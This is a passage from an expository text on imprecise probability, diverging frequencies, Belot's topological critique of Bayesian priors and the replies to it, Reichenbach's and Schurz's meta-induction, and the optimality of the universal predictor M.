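A forecaster can also describe an unstable frequency by a fixed range instead of changing the forecasts. Peter Walley and Terrence Fine did this in 1982. According to *Statistical inference with belief functions* (2026), they estimated a lower probability by the lowest relative frequency observed from symbol k(n) to symbol n, where k(n) grows without limit so that early chance fluctuations stop affecting the estimate. On the source with biases of 1/4 and 3/4, the frequency makes several full swings between symbol 1,000 and symbol 1,000,000, so the lower estimate is about 5/12 and the upper estimate is about 7/12.

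Walley and Fine mostly started from an imprecise probability for each single trial and derived the behaviour of repeated trials from it. In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) start from the sequence alone. Richard von Mises defined probability as the limit of a relative frequency, which leaves it undefined when no limit exists. Fröhlich and colleagues replace the limit with the set of all values that the running frequency comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often. For the frequency of 1s in a binary sequence, this set is an interval, or a single point if the frequency converges, and its endpoints are the lower and upper probabilities of a 1.

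Every interval arises in this way from some sequence, because one can add 1s until the share of 1s passes the upper end, then add 0s until it falls below the lower end, and repeat. Fröhlich and colleagues prove a similar result for any finite number of outcomes. They conclude that whenever someone represents beliefs by a range of expected values, the long-run averages of some sequence cover exactly that range.

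They also apply the range to decisions. Suppose that at every step a seller sells, for a fixed price, a contract that pays 1 euro if the next symbol is a 1. The seller accepts a price only if any average loss per contract shrinks towards zero in the long run. On the source with biases of 1/4 and 3/4, the lowest acceptable price is 7/12 of a euro, or 58.3 cents. By the same standard, a buyer who has to buy at every step would pay at most 41.7 cents. At a price of 50 cents, the seller's average result per contract swings forever between a profit and a loss of 8.3 cents.

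Conditioning on the right event removes part of the instability. Fröhlich and colleagues define a conditional probability by counting only the occasions when the condition held. They prove that, if the condition's lower probability is above zero, this amounts to applying Bayes' rule separately to every probability in the set. Suppose each outcome also records the kind of block it came from. Of all outcomes, the share from blocks with bias 3/4 swings between 1/3 and 2/3, and the share that are also 1s from those blocks swings between 1/4 and 1/2. But the second share divided by the first converges to 3/4, so the probability of a 1 within these blocks is a single number instead of a range.

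A practical weakness is that no finite part of a sequence determines its long-run limits. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability* (2023), a shorter version of the same work, accepts this criticism and concludes that the theory implies nothing about finite data without further assumptions about how frequencies behave in selected parts of the sequence.

### Customers who choose when to bet

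The price of 58.3 cents is safe only if the seller sells at every step. Customers who know the block rule can choose to buy only in the blocks with bias 3/4. The seller then pays out an average of 75 cents per contract and loses an average of 16.7 cents. No fixed price below 75 cents is safe against these customers.

De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness Is Inherently Imprecise*, study ranges that remain valid under this kind of selection. A forecaster announces an interval and must buy the contract at the lower end or sell it at the upper end, in whatever quantity a bettor chooses. De Cooman and De Bock call a sequence random for the interval if no betting strategy of a specified computable kind can make unlimited money on it without borrowing. It follows that whenever a computable rule selects infinitely many positions from such a sequence, the share of 1s among them must stay within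 the interval in the long run.

This interval can be much wider than the range of the overall frequency. On the plain doubling blocks, a bettor who knows the rule can bet on 1 exactly when the next bit is 1, so only the interval from 0 to 1 is safe. The same holds for any computable sequence with infinitely many 0s and infinitely many 1s, even if its frequency converges.

| Source | Long-run range of the share of 1s | Narrowest interval for which the sequence is random | M's forecasts approach |
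|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 010101… | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Doubling blocks | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Biases of 1/4 and 3/4 at alternate steps | 1/2 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 or 3/4 |
| Biases of 1/4 and 3/4 in doubling blocks | 5/12 to 7/12 | 1/4 to 3/4 | 1/4 or 3/4 |

The entries for the random sources hold with probability 1.

A narrowest interval does not always exist. De Cooman and De Bock consider a coin whose probability of a 1 is alternately above and below 1/2, by √(8/(n + 33)) at step n. After a million steps, the deviation is about 0.003. The share of 1s converges to 1/2, but the deviations shrink so slowly that a bettor who follows them can win without limit against a fixed forecast of 1/2. Any interval that extends even slightly to both sides of 1/2 prevents this.

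The interval also depends on what bettors can compute, so it may be narrower than the range of the source's true probabilities. When an incompressible sequence determines whether each bias is 1/4 or 3/4, the output is almost surely random with respect to the fair coin. The seller can safely charge 50 cents at every step, because no computable strategy can tell which contracts are worth 75 cents.

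### A fixed price or a changing one?

A seller who can change the price can charge R's forecast at each step instead of a fixed 58.3 or 75 cents. The price then approaches 25 cents in one kind of block and 75 cents in the other. By Kusum's theorem, the average profit or loss per contract goes to zero on every sequence, provided the number of contracts sold keeps growing and customers decide how much to buy by a computable rule that varies continuously with the price. A fixed price of 75 cents is also safe, but in half of the blocks it is three times what the contract is worth, so informed customers will not buy.

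Changing forecasts also lead to better guesses. When the share of 1s swings between 5/12 and 7/12, no constant guess is right more than half the time throughout, but guesses based on M's forecasts are eventually right about three quarters of the time. The best log loss that a fixed forecast can guarantee is 1 bit per symbol, compared with 0.811 bits for forecasts that approach the true probabilities.

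A range for the long-run average is more useful than a next-symbol forecast to someone who has to commit in advance, such as a seller who signs a permanent contract at one price or decides how much money to hold in reserve. A forecast of 3/4 for the next symbol doesn't show that the long-run average will repeatedly fall to 5/12. For a source that a program describes, the correct probabilities for the whole future also determine the range, but they can't be recovered from it, since the average of a deterministic sequence can swing between the same limits.

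Vervoort (2026), in *A unified interpretation of probability*, holds that probability has a value only where frequencies stabilise under similar conditions. If repeated measurements of a magnetic field jump from 0.5 to 0.7 tesla, a physicist concludes that the conditions have changed and looks for the cause. Vervoort recommends the same response when frequencies fail to stabilise. This works for the source with biases of 1/4 and 3/4 in doubling blocks, because the block rule is the cause and frequencies are stable within each kind of block. M in effect searches all computable rules for such a cause.

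A search for narrower forecasts can fail. For any interval, De Cooman and De Bock construct a sequence that is random for that interval but not for any computable forecaster whose intervals are always narrower by at least some fixed amount, even if those intervals change with the history. The construction targets each such forecaster infinitely often. Suppose the interval runs from 1/4 to 3/4. If the targeted forecaster's interval ends clearly below 3/4, the source sets the probability of a 1 close to 3/4. Otherwise the forecaster's interval must start above 1/4, because it is too narrow to cover the whole range, and the source sets the probability close to 1/4. A bettor can exploit these errors to win unlimited money from the forecaster.

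The source in this construction has a precise probability at every step, but no program can calculate these probabilities. R's forecasts still converge to the interval from 1/4 to 3/4 with probability 1, and they are calibrated in the continuous sense. They need not come close to the probabilities the source uses.

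## Are sequences without limiting frequencies rare?

Whether sequences with divergent frequencies are rare depends on how one measures the size of a set of infinite sequences. Fair coin flips produce such a sequence with probability zero, but in the topological sense of "almost every", almost every sequence has divergent frequencies.

There are as many binary sequences with divergent frequencies as there are binary sequences altogether, so counting them does not settle whether they are rare. In the doubling blocks, the symbols at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on can be replaced with any others. These squares fill only 1,000 of the first million positions, and a shrinking share after that, so the share of 1s still never converges. Each way of filling the squares gives a different sequence, and there are as many ways to fill them as there are binary sequences.

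### Probability zero under a fair coin

After n tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the share of 1s differs from 1/2 by more than d is at most 2e^(−2d²n). For d = 0.01 and n = 100,000, this is about 4 in a billion. Adding up the bounds for every n from 100,000 on gives a chance below 1 in 48,000 that the share is ever outside 0.49 to 0.51 from then on. This total goes to zero as the starting n grows, and the same holds for every d above zero, so the share converges to 1/2 with probability 1.

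This result describes one particular source. As Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability*, if a coin lands 1 a third of the time, the sequences whose share of 1s converges to 1/2 also have probability zero. If a source emits the doubling blocks, the share of 1s fails to converge with probability 1.

### Typical in the topological sense

Topology provides a notion of size that doesn't require choosing a source. A set of sequences is open if every member has a finite beginning that guarantees membership. It is dense if every finite string begins some member. A set is comeagre if it contains the intersection of countably many dense open sets, and meagre if its complement is comeagre. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, calls a property typical if the sequences that have it form a comeagre set.

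The definition is easier to picture as a game in which two players build a sequence by taking turns adding a finite block of any length. A property is typical exactly when the second player has a strategy that guarantees it.

The proof that divergence is typical starts with the set of sequences whose share of 1s exceeds 1 − 1/m at some position after N, where m and N are any whole numbers. This set is open because the first n symbols determine the share at position n. It is also dense, because adding more than (m − 1)k ones to any string of length k brings the share above 1 − 1/m, and adding more 1s keeps it there until the string is longer than N. By the same argument with 0s, the sequences whose share of 1s falls below 1/m at some position after N also form a dense open set.

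There are only countably many pairs of m and N, so sequences that lie in all of these sets are typical. In any such sequence, the share of 1s comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues credit this result to Calude and Zamfirescu (1999) and prove a more general version.

The share of 1s moves in ever smaller steps as the sequence grows, so on a typical sequence it also comes arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1 infinitely often. The doubling blocks are not typical, because their share of 1s swings over too small a range. No other computable sequence is typical either, because there are only countably many computable sequences and every countable set of sequences is meagre.

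Typical sequences can look orderly for long stretches. Belot shows that, for every n, a typical sequence begins with some string repeated n times.

### Every predictor fails on a typical sequence

The same method works for wrong guesses. For any predictor, computable or not, the set of sequences on which it guesses wrong at least once after position N is open, because a wrong guess depends only on the symbols up to that point. The set is also dense, because we can extend any string past position N and then add the symbol that the predictor does not guess. The predictor is wrong infinitely often on any sequence that lies in these sets for every N.

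Countably many predictors still give only countably many sets to intersect. On a typical sequence, M, normalised M and every computable predictor therefore make infinitely many wrong predictions.

A fair coin does that too, but the proof gives a stronger result if one adds a long run of wrong guesses instead of a single one. After a string of length k, more than 99k wrong guesses in a row bring the predictor's share of mistakes above 99 per cent, and the same number of right guesses would bring it below 1 per cent. On a typical sequence, each predictor's share of mistakes therefore keeps returning close to 1 and close to 0.

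M's average log loss swings just as widely. It comes close to 1 bit per symbol after the long runs of wrong guesses. It cannot exceed 1 bit in the long run, because M dominates the fair coin. When the share of 1s is close to 0 or 1, the average loss is close to zero, because M does nearly as well as a rule that counts frequencies. On a typical sequence, M's guesses and its forecasts therefore both do badly at times, though its regret against each computable predictor stays bounded, as it does on every sequence.

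### Which priors leave room for divergence?

A Bayesian starts with a probability measure over sequences, called a prior, and conditions it on each new symbol. Many statistical models use an exchangeable prior, under which the probability of a string depends only on how many 0s and 1s it contains. Bruno de Finetti proved that every exchangeable prior is a mixture of coins with different biases. Any such prior therefore assigns probability zero to the set of sequences whose frequencies never converge, and conditioning on data cannot raise a probability of zero.

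Laplace's rule comes from an exchangeable prior. A second prior could give the infinite sequence of doubling blocks a probability of one in a million and otherwise agree with Laplace's. The sequence's first 31 symbols contain ten 1s, and Laplace's prior gives them a probability of 10!·21!/32!, or about 1 in 1.42 billion. After those symbols, the odds under the second prior are about 1,400 to 1 in favour of the doubling blocks, while the full sequence still has probability zero under Laplace's prior.

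M resembles the second prior. Its mixture includes every computable sequence with divergent frequencies, so M doesn't rule out divergence in advance, and evidence can make it probable.

However, Belot notes that every prior gives probability zero to some typical (comeagre) set. The proof for binary sequences is short. At most countably many single sequences can have positive probability, so every finite string has an infinite continuation with probability zero. For each positive integer m, the ith string in a list of all finite strings can be extended along such a continuation until its probability is below 2^(−m−i). The sequences that begin with one of these extended strings form a dense open set with probability below 2^(−m). The intersection of these sets over all m is comeagre and has probability zero.

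The argument also applies to normalised M, which gives positive probability to the sequences that swing between 0 and 1 but probability zero to some smaller set that is still typical.

### Certain of success where failure is typical

Belot bases an objection to Bayesianism on this clash. Suppose a Bayesian sees a sequence one symbol at a time and wants to know whether it is eventually periodic, meaning that from some point on it repeats a fixed pattern. The Bayesian succeeds if the probability they assign to "yes" eventually stays at or above 1/2 when the answer is yes, and below 1/2 when it is no. Lévy's Upward Theorem implies that every prior assigns probability 1 to success.

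Belot calls a prior open-minded about the question if, after any data, some continuation would bring the probability of a yes to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. One such prior gives half its weight to a fair coin and spreads the other half over all eventually periodic sequences. If the sequence of all 0s has weight 1/8, ten initial 0s raise the probability of a yes above 0.99. A long continuation that resembles coin tosses then lowers it, and a long repeating pattern after that raises it again.

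For every k, the sequences that make the Bayesian change sides at least k times form a dense open set. A typical sequence, in the topological sense, therefore makes the Bayesian change sides infinitely often. The set of sequences on which the Bayesian succeeds is thus meagre, even though the prior assigns it probability 1.

Belot points out that any open-minded method of guessing fails in the same way, so the failure does not count against Bayesians in particular. He objects that Bayesians must be certain they will succeed. Someone who adopts a prior as the best available for this question cannot consistently also say that it might fail in the long run.

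The argument also applies to normalised M and the question whether the share of 1s converges. After any string, endless 0s would bring the probability of convergence towards 1, and alternating blocks of 0s and 1s that keep doubling in length would bring it towards 0, because normalised M gives both continuations positive probability. On a typical sequence, this probability therefore crosses 1/2 infinitely often, even though normalised M assigns probability 1 to the set of sequences on which it converges to the correct value. Under an exchangeable prior, the probability does converge on typical sequences, but to the wrong value.

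### Should belief follow topology?

In a 2015 reply that Zaffora Blando quotes, Simon Huttegger rejects this use of topology. He sees no reason for a general principle connecting topology, which is a theory of closeness and limits, with probability, which is a theory of rational belief. This is a good answer to anyone who infers that "typical" sequences are likely. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about certainty, which requires only that the failures be too many and too ordinary to dismiss.

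Cisewski and colleagues argue that the topological standard of modesty defeats itself, because its stricter form requires an immodest prior. They read Belot as demanding that a modest prior never give probability 1 to a meagre set and, more strictly, that it give every meagre set probability zero. The sequences whose frequencies do not swing all the way between 0 and 1 form a meagre set. A prior that met the stricter demand would therefore give probability 1 to frequencies swinging that widely, and no data could lower that probability.

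The reply succeeds against those demands, but they may be stronger than Belot needs. Belot knew that no ordinary prior can meet even the weaker demand, since every prior gives probability zero to some comeagre set. Belot's objection is that this set can be the very one on which the Bayesian fails.

Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether shared evidence can bring people with different priors to agree. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, two people who agree on which events have probability zero expect their opinions to merge. If they disagree about that, each can adopt a mixture that gives some weight to everyone's prior. By this standard, Laplace's prior is immodest towards someone who takes the doubling blocks seriously, and giving those blocks a small weight fixes the problem. M likewise gives some weight to every computable source. But the standard only concerns agreement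 within a given group, whose members may all neglect the sequence that actually occurs.

### Giving up countable additivity

In a 2016 reply, Adam Elga accepts that humility is reasonable and drops countable additivity, the assumption that rules it out. Lévy's theorem requires this assumption, which states that the probability of a countable union of incompatible events is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an event can be certain to happen eventually and yet have probability zero of happening by any given time.

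In Elga's example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, one of two coins is in use, each with probability 1/2. The first lands 1 with probability 0.9 until some change point and 0.1 afterwards, and the second does the reverse. The change is certain to come, but for every n, the probability that it comes within n tosses is zero. An observer who sees mostly 1s therefore infers that the first coin is in use and predicts a long-run share of 0.1. If the share later does approach 0.1, the observer becomes ever more certain of the false conclusion that the second coin is in use, has yet to change, and will have a long-run share of 0.9.

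Elga concludes from this that a coherent Bayesian can expect to fail. Cisewski and colleagues object that the observer gives probability zero to ever having seen data from after the change, and so remains confident at every stage of approaching the truth. The observer is also certain that the share converges to 0.1 or 0.9, and so still gives probability 1 to a meagre set. Gong and colleagues argue in *Deceptive Credences* that such beliefs are not modest, because they can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis.

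Another response is to give up precise probabilities. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians with a single prior, but holds that it does not extend neatly to those who represent belief by a set of priors.

In *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) study how much confidence a prior can support without countable additivity. They take a countable set of sequences treated as lawful, such as all computable ones, and give each positive probability. Someone with such a prior can still doubt that lawful data will ever make it nearly certain that some law holds, or that the data will single out the right law given that one holds. Either doubt can occur without the other. A prior is free of both exactly when it is countably additive on the events needed to state the two doubts.

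Anyone with coherent beliefs who gives a lawful sequence a positive probability c becomes nearly certain of its next 1,000 symbols after seeing enough of it. The probability of the first t symbols never rises as t grows and never falls below c, so it converges to a positive number. The probability of the next 1,000 symbols given the first t is the probability of the first t + 1,000 divided by that of the first t, so it goes to 1.

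This argument requires neither countable additivity nor stable frequencies, so it applies to the doubling blocks. M predicts them well for a similar reason. Elga's proposal therefore allows doubt about the infinite future, but not lasting doubt that the next 1,000 symbols will follow a law that already has positive probability.

### Which sequences lead a Bayesian astray?

Probability and topology do not conflict on some questions. Zaffora Blando shows that if a prior gives every finite string positive probability, its estimates of any continuous quantity converge to the truth on every sequence. A quantity is continuous if a long enough beginning of the sequence determines it to any desired precision. One example is the number whose binary digits are the sequence, since the first n symbols determine it to within 2^(−n). Whether the share of 1s converges is different, because no finite beginning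 affects the answer.

Zaffora Blando also identifies particular typical sequences, the 1-generic ones. A 1-generic sequence belongs to every dense open set whose defining beginnings a program can list. The sets in the proof about the share of 1s are of this kind, so the share of 1s in every 1-generic sequence swings between 0 and 1. These sequences therefore fail the law of large numbers, but they pass a weaker test of randomness called Kurtz randomness. For any prior that gives every string positive probability, they belong to every open set that has probability 1 and whose defining beginnings a program can list.

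Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, use such tests to describe success and failure. They consider computable priors and non-negative quantities that a program can approximate from below and whose average under the prior it can compute. Estimates of all these quantities converge to the correct finite values on exactly the Schnorr random sequences, which include every Martin-Löf random sequence. For a wider class of quantities, whose averages may be uncomputable, the estimates all converge on exactly the density random sequences, a narrower set.

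For an example of failure, let the prior be a fair coin, and let the quantity be the number of symbols that agree with the doubling blocks before the first disagreement. Its average is 1. After n agreeing symbols, the Bayesian expects n + 1, because the remaining tosses are still fair and add 1 on average. This estimate grows without bound on the doubling blocks, but on every other sequence it becomes correct at the first disagreement.

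Huttegger and colleagues use their theorems to answer Belot's charge that little is known about where Bayesians fail. For these classes of quantities, the failures occur on sequences that are not random by the prior's standard. Under a fair-coin prior, the non-random sequences include every sequence whose frequencies diverge and every computable sequence. Being certain of success then amounts to being certain that the source behaves as the prior describes. This makes the certainty easier to understand but gives no independent reason to trust the prior.

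The theorems also show that a Bayesian can sometimes know how close the estimates are. On some Schnorr random sequences, each quantity in the first class has a computable rate of convergence. For some priors, however, every density random sequence has at least one quantity in the wider class with no computable rate of convergence. These results don't apply directly to normalised M, which is not a computable prior.

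### What size can establish about a real source

A probability of zero is informative about a real source only if the measure describes that source. For example, Birkhoff's theorem justifies neglecting divergent frequencies when there is good reason to think that a source is stationary, but the theorem doesn't provide that reason.

Counting finite strings doesn't avoid this dependence, because counting every string equally amounts to assuming a fair coin. Under that assumption, fewer than one in 10^86 strings of a million symbols has a share of 1s outside the range from 0.49 to 0.51.

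Category arguments show only that a finite record from any source cannot rule out diverging frequencies or the failure of a given predictor, because every finite beginning has some continuation that produces each outcome. They do not show how often real sources produce such continuations, since a dense open set can have a tiny probability. The result also depends on treating sequences as close when they share a long beginning. Belot mentions that under an unorthodox topology on the unit interval, the meagre sets are exactly those of length zero.

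Long records would help little in recognising a typical sequence. For a symbol's share to swing between 0.01 and 0.99, the sequence must become at least 99 times longer, so a million symbols can hold at most three such swings and a trillion at most six. A source that changed a few times and then settled permanently could produce the same record.

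## Does doing as well as every computable rival justify relying on it?

No finite record can show that M will keep predicting a source well, so the reason for relying on M has to come from elsewhere, and its reliability or optimality might provide one. A predictor is reliable for a class of sources if its forecasts approach the true probabilities of every source in the class, with probability 1. It is optimal for a class of rivals if its total loss never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed number of bits, whatever the sequence. Solomonoff's theorem shows that M is reliable for computable sources, and the regret bound shows that it is optimal among computable predictors.

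Reliability depends on the assumption that nature produces only computable sources. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, as far as he knows, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". Optimality seems to need only the weaker assumption that the people who make predictions are limited to computable methods.

### Reichenbach's vindication

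Hume argued that the past success of induction cannot justify it, because inferring future success from past success is itself induction. In the 1930s Reichenbach tried to prove only that induction works if any method does.

Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* divides the argument into two cases. If the relative frequency has a limit, the straight rule finds it, because the observed frequency approaches the limit by definition. If there is no limit, no method can find one. So nobody loses anything by using the straight rule.

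Even when a limit exists, the argument doesn't single out the straight rule. A rule that estimates 0.9 for the first billion symbols and then switches to the observed frequency also converges to the limit.

When frequencies diverge, the argument shows only that no method can find a limiting frequency, because none exists. Some method might still predict the symbols, and on the doubling blocks one does so perfectly. Herz raised this objection in 1936.

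Reichenbach replied that we can also use induction to extrapolate the success of other methods. On the doubling blocks, the share of 1s never converges, but the block rule always guesses correctly, so someone who extrapolates its success will trust it. However, Reichenbach never worked out how the two uses of induction fit together when they conflict. For example, at the start of a block of 1s, the frequency of symbols favours a 0 but the block rule's record favours a 1.

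### Extrapolating the success of methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz resolves this conflict by separating two levels of induction. Object-induction extrapolates from past events, and meta-induction extrapolates from the past success of prediction methods. Schurz first proves mathematically that meta-induction does almost as well as the best accessible method in every possible world. We know from experience that object-induction has been the most successful method so far, so by meta-induction we should keep using it.

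A meta-inductive predictor forecasts a weighted average of the accessible methods' forecasts, giving more weight to methods that have done well. It needs a convex loss function, meaning the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the individual forecasts' losses. If the loss is also bounded and there are K methods, the predictor's average loss after n steps exceeds that of the best method so far by an amount of order √(ln K / n). For 16 methods, this is about 0.017 after 10,000 steps and 0.0017 after a million, up to a constant factor.

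The methods' success rates need not converge either. Suppose the only accessible methods are "always 1" and "always 0", and the source emits the doubling blocks. "Always 1" has been right two thirds of the time at the end of each block of 1s, and "always 0" about two thirds of the time at the end of each block of 0s, so the lead changes in every block. The guarantee doesn't require the predictor's or the leader's success rate to converge, because it compares the two at the same moment.

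The predictor is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best method in its pool, and that method may do badly. Whenever the share of 1s passes 1/2, both methods have been wrong half the time, and the predictor may have been too. If the block rule is in the pool from the start, the predictor's average loss goes to zero.

Sterkenburg accepts much of the argument but limits its conclusion. Another method could later have the best record, so meta-induction justifies following object-induction for now, but not adopting it permanently. In a second paper with the same main title, Sterkenburg (2019) argues that because people keep inventing methods, Schurz needs a form of optimality that covers an expanding pool of them.

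*Metainduction over Unboundedly Many Prediction Methods* (2022) extends the theorem to pools whose size grows less than exponentially with time. If the pool doubles at every step, ln K / n in the bound above stays at 0.69, so the guaranteed limit on the excess never shrinks.

M competes with infinitely many predictors from the start. For every string of n symbols, some computable predictor predicts exactly that string, so there are at least 2^n different rivals after n steps. M handles this by giving them unequal weights. Its regret is at most 20 bits against a rival with a 20-bit description, but it can be a million bits against one with a million-bit description.

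### The no-free-lunch objection

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general advantage for meta-induction. If every binary sequence of a given length has equal weight, half of the possible continuations of any record begin with 0 and half with 1, so every method guesses right half the time on average.

Past experience cannot supply the missing preference unless some preference was there already. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a model of evolution. Each creature has a fixed response to each of 19 situations, and each response is one of 19 possible ones. One situation arises each day, and only creatures with the right response survive. After three days, all survivors respond correctly to the three situations they have faced. But if the original population contained every possible set of responses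 in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 responds correctly to a new situation on the fourth day.

Wolpert (2021) argues in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* that the problem does not depend on a uniform prior. For any two methods A and B, loosely speaking, A outperforms B under "as many priors" as B outperforms A.

Schurz (2023) replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* that weighting priors equally brings back the uniform prior. Two-symbol sequences show that this is right. A prior gives probabilities to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and an equal average over all such priors gives each string 1/4, as a fair coin does. Schurz's own example, an average over coins of every bias, is less suitable. It gives the first symbol a probability of 1/2, but it leads to Laplace's rule, which gives a second 1 a probability of 2/3 after a first 1, so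 it allows learning where the uniform prior does not.

The uniform prior assigns total probability zero to the infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods. Schurz objects to ruling these sequences out in advance, because intelligent prediction can succeed only on them. Wolpert also describes a competitor that does the opposite of meta-induction and beats it under some priors. Schurz replies that meta-induction is optimal only among accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions the meta-inductivist can see. Once the competitor is accessible, the meta-inductivist can match its success.

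Schurz points out that the theorem also requires a scoring rule that gives every forecast the same total loss over the possible outcomes. The absolute difference between forecast and symbol meets this condition. A forecast of 0.9 loses 0.1 or 0.9, and a forecast of 0.5 loses 0.5 either way, so both total 1. Log loss fails the condition because a forecast of 0.9 loses 0.15 or 3.32 bits, a total of 3.47, while a forecast of 0.5 loses 1 bit either way, a total of 2.

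M's preference for computable patterns can add only a little to its log loss, compared with a forecaster who always gives probability 1/2. If the fair coin has a weight of 2^(−10), M's loss is never more than 10 bits higher. If the sequence of doubling blocks has a weight of 2^(−100), M's loss on a million of its symbols is at least 999,900 bits lower. M's values for all strings of one length sum to at most 1, so it can beat that forecaster by more than 100 bits on at most one string in 2^100. These bounds limit the extra loss from betting on patterns, but they don't show that the world contains any.

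### Is the universal predictor an available method?

M achieves what Reichenbach wanted, with computable predictors in place of limiting frequencies. It succeeds on a single sequence whenever any computable predictor does. If a computable predictor's forecasts approach the actual symbols of a sequence, then from some point on, the symbol it gives the higher probability is always the right one. A program can therefore store the sequence up to that point and generate the rest from the predictor's forecasts. This makes the sequence computable, so M's forecasts approach the actual symbols too.

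Reichenbach wanted to justify a method that people could use. If only computable predictors count as rivals because only they are available, the universal predictor must be computable too, but Putnam's diagonal argument shows that it cannot be. Sterkenburg concludes that the optimal method is then not one that anyone can choose.

Levin's semimeasures seem to avoid this problem, much as allowing programs that run forever avoids a similar one in the theory of computable functions. Suppose an always-halting program could take two numbers i and x and return the output of the ith program on a list of all always-halting programs, run on input x. Setting i = x and adding 1 to the output would give an always-halting program that differs from every program on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list also includes programs that may run forever, the contradiction disappears, because adding 1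 to a missing output still gives no output. Similarly, M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures and is itself one of them. If every member of that class counts as an available method, M is both available and optimal.

Sterkenburg objects that a prediction method has to provide forecasts, and M's forecasts are ratios of its values. For normalised M, no program can list rising underestimates that converge to these ratios. If one could, its underestimates for 0 and 1 would eventually sum to more than 0.999. Since the true forecasts sum to 1, each underestimate would then be within 0.001 of the true forecast. Normalised M's forecasts would therefore be computable, and Putnam's argument would produce a computable sequence on which they fail.

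M can lose probability, so its forecasts may never sum to 0.999. But Sterkenburg's earlier proof, which uses runs of 1s broken by single 0s, rules out such underestimates for M too.

M's forecasts are only limit-computable, so a program's estimates of them may get worse before they converge. If we count such forecasts as available, we must also count every other limit-computable predictor as a rival. One of these rivals correctly predicts every symbol of a sequence on which M is always wrong, so it has no loss while M loses at least one bit per symbol. The same construction works against any other limit-computable predictor.

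A stronger oracle does not help, because a machine with that oracle can run Putnam's construction against any predictor that uses it. Sterkenburg shows that this holds at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how strong an oracle they need. A reflective oracle makes R optimal among the machines that share it. But even when R is limit-computable, some limit-computable predictor outside that class defeats it.

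Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem by accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits all the data and replacing it when it fails. This method finds the true computable hypothesis if someone eventually proposes it. But Sterkenburg notes that no program can list exactly the computable hypotheses, so a complete supply of proposals has to come from outside the method. A Bayesian who receives the same proposals can do equally well by mixing them.

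One could also drop the requirement that a method be available and rely on M's reliability alone. In that case, Sterkenburg sees no clear reason to prefer M to a mixture over computable measures, which loses no probability and rests on a more natural assumption about the source.

### What a better rival must already know

Ebtekar and colleagues adopt Schurz's idea of accessible methods but measure accessibility by information. They allow an adversary to choose the data. Let q be an infinite string containing everything a predictor's designers can look up, such as software, textbooks and past observations. M_q is a version of M whose programs can all read q.

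A rival is a predictor with code p, which may be infinitely long and may use random bits. The information that p holds about a string x, beyond what q already provides, is

I_q(p : x) = log(M_pq(x) / M_q(x)),

where M_pq can read both strings. It is the number of bits that M_q would save on x if it could also read the rival's code. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that, for every x,

regret of M_q against the rival ≤ I_q(p : x) + a constant.

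The constant does not depend on the rival, the background data or x.

The proof compares M_q with M_p, a version that can read only the rival's code. One of the machines in M_p's mixture runs that code on coin flips, so M_p gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the rival's probability. The regret is therefore at most log(M_p(x)/M_q(x)) plus a constant. This logarithm splits into two parts:

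log(M_p(x)/M_q(x)) = log(M_pq(x)/M_q(x)) − log(M_pq(x)/M_p(x)).

The first part is I_q(p : x). The second part is the information that q holds about x beyond p. The second part cannot fall below zero by more than a constant, because a machine with access to q can ignore q. Dropping the second part gives the theorem.

The source with biases of 1/4 and 3/4 shows that the bound can be nearly tight. If q holds no information about the random sequence β that sets the biases, a rival whose code contains β beats M_q by about 189,000 bits over a million symbols. Access to β would save M_q about the same number of bits, so the bound and the regret agree up to small terms.

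The older bound is the length of the rival's description, which is infinite here because β is endless and incompressible. That bound is also infinite for a rival whose code includes an endless table of coin flips unrelated to the data, but the new bound is small for such a rival because the table holds almost no information about the data.

A second theorem limits how people could produce a better rival. Suppose a program with r bits of new code uses q and random bits to write the rival. On average, the rival contains at most r bits, plus a constant, of information about any given x. The chance that it contains over 20 bits more than this is below one in a million. Designers who share M_q's background and add 500 bits of their own can therefore expect to beat M_q by at most about 500 bits.

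### Does the information bound answer Sterkenburg?

Ebtekar and colleagues apply their bound to limit-computable rivals, the kind that prevented M from being optimal. In practice, anyone using such a rival has to stop it after a finite time and take its current estimates, which makes it an ordinary computable predictor. The stopped version's advantage over M_q is at most the number of bits needed to describe the stopping time, plus the information in the original code and a constant.

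A stopping time with a short description can still be enormous. The longest running time of any k-bit program that halts is called a busy beaver number, and it grows faster than any computable function of k. To beat M_q by 1,000 bits, a short limit-computable rival may have to run for about as long as the longest-running 1,000-bit program that halts.

The longest-running five-state Turing machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. A six-state machine is known to run, before halting, for more steps than a tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos.

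This weakens one part of Sterkenburg's argument. The predictor that defeats M is limit-computable, but nobody could wait for its answers. Approximating M well enough to compete with a short, fast rival takes much less computation, although the extra running time still grows exponentially with the length of the rival's program.

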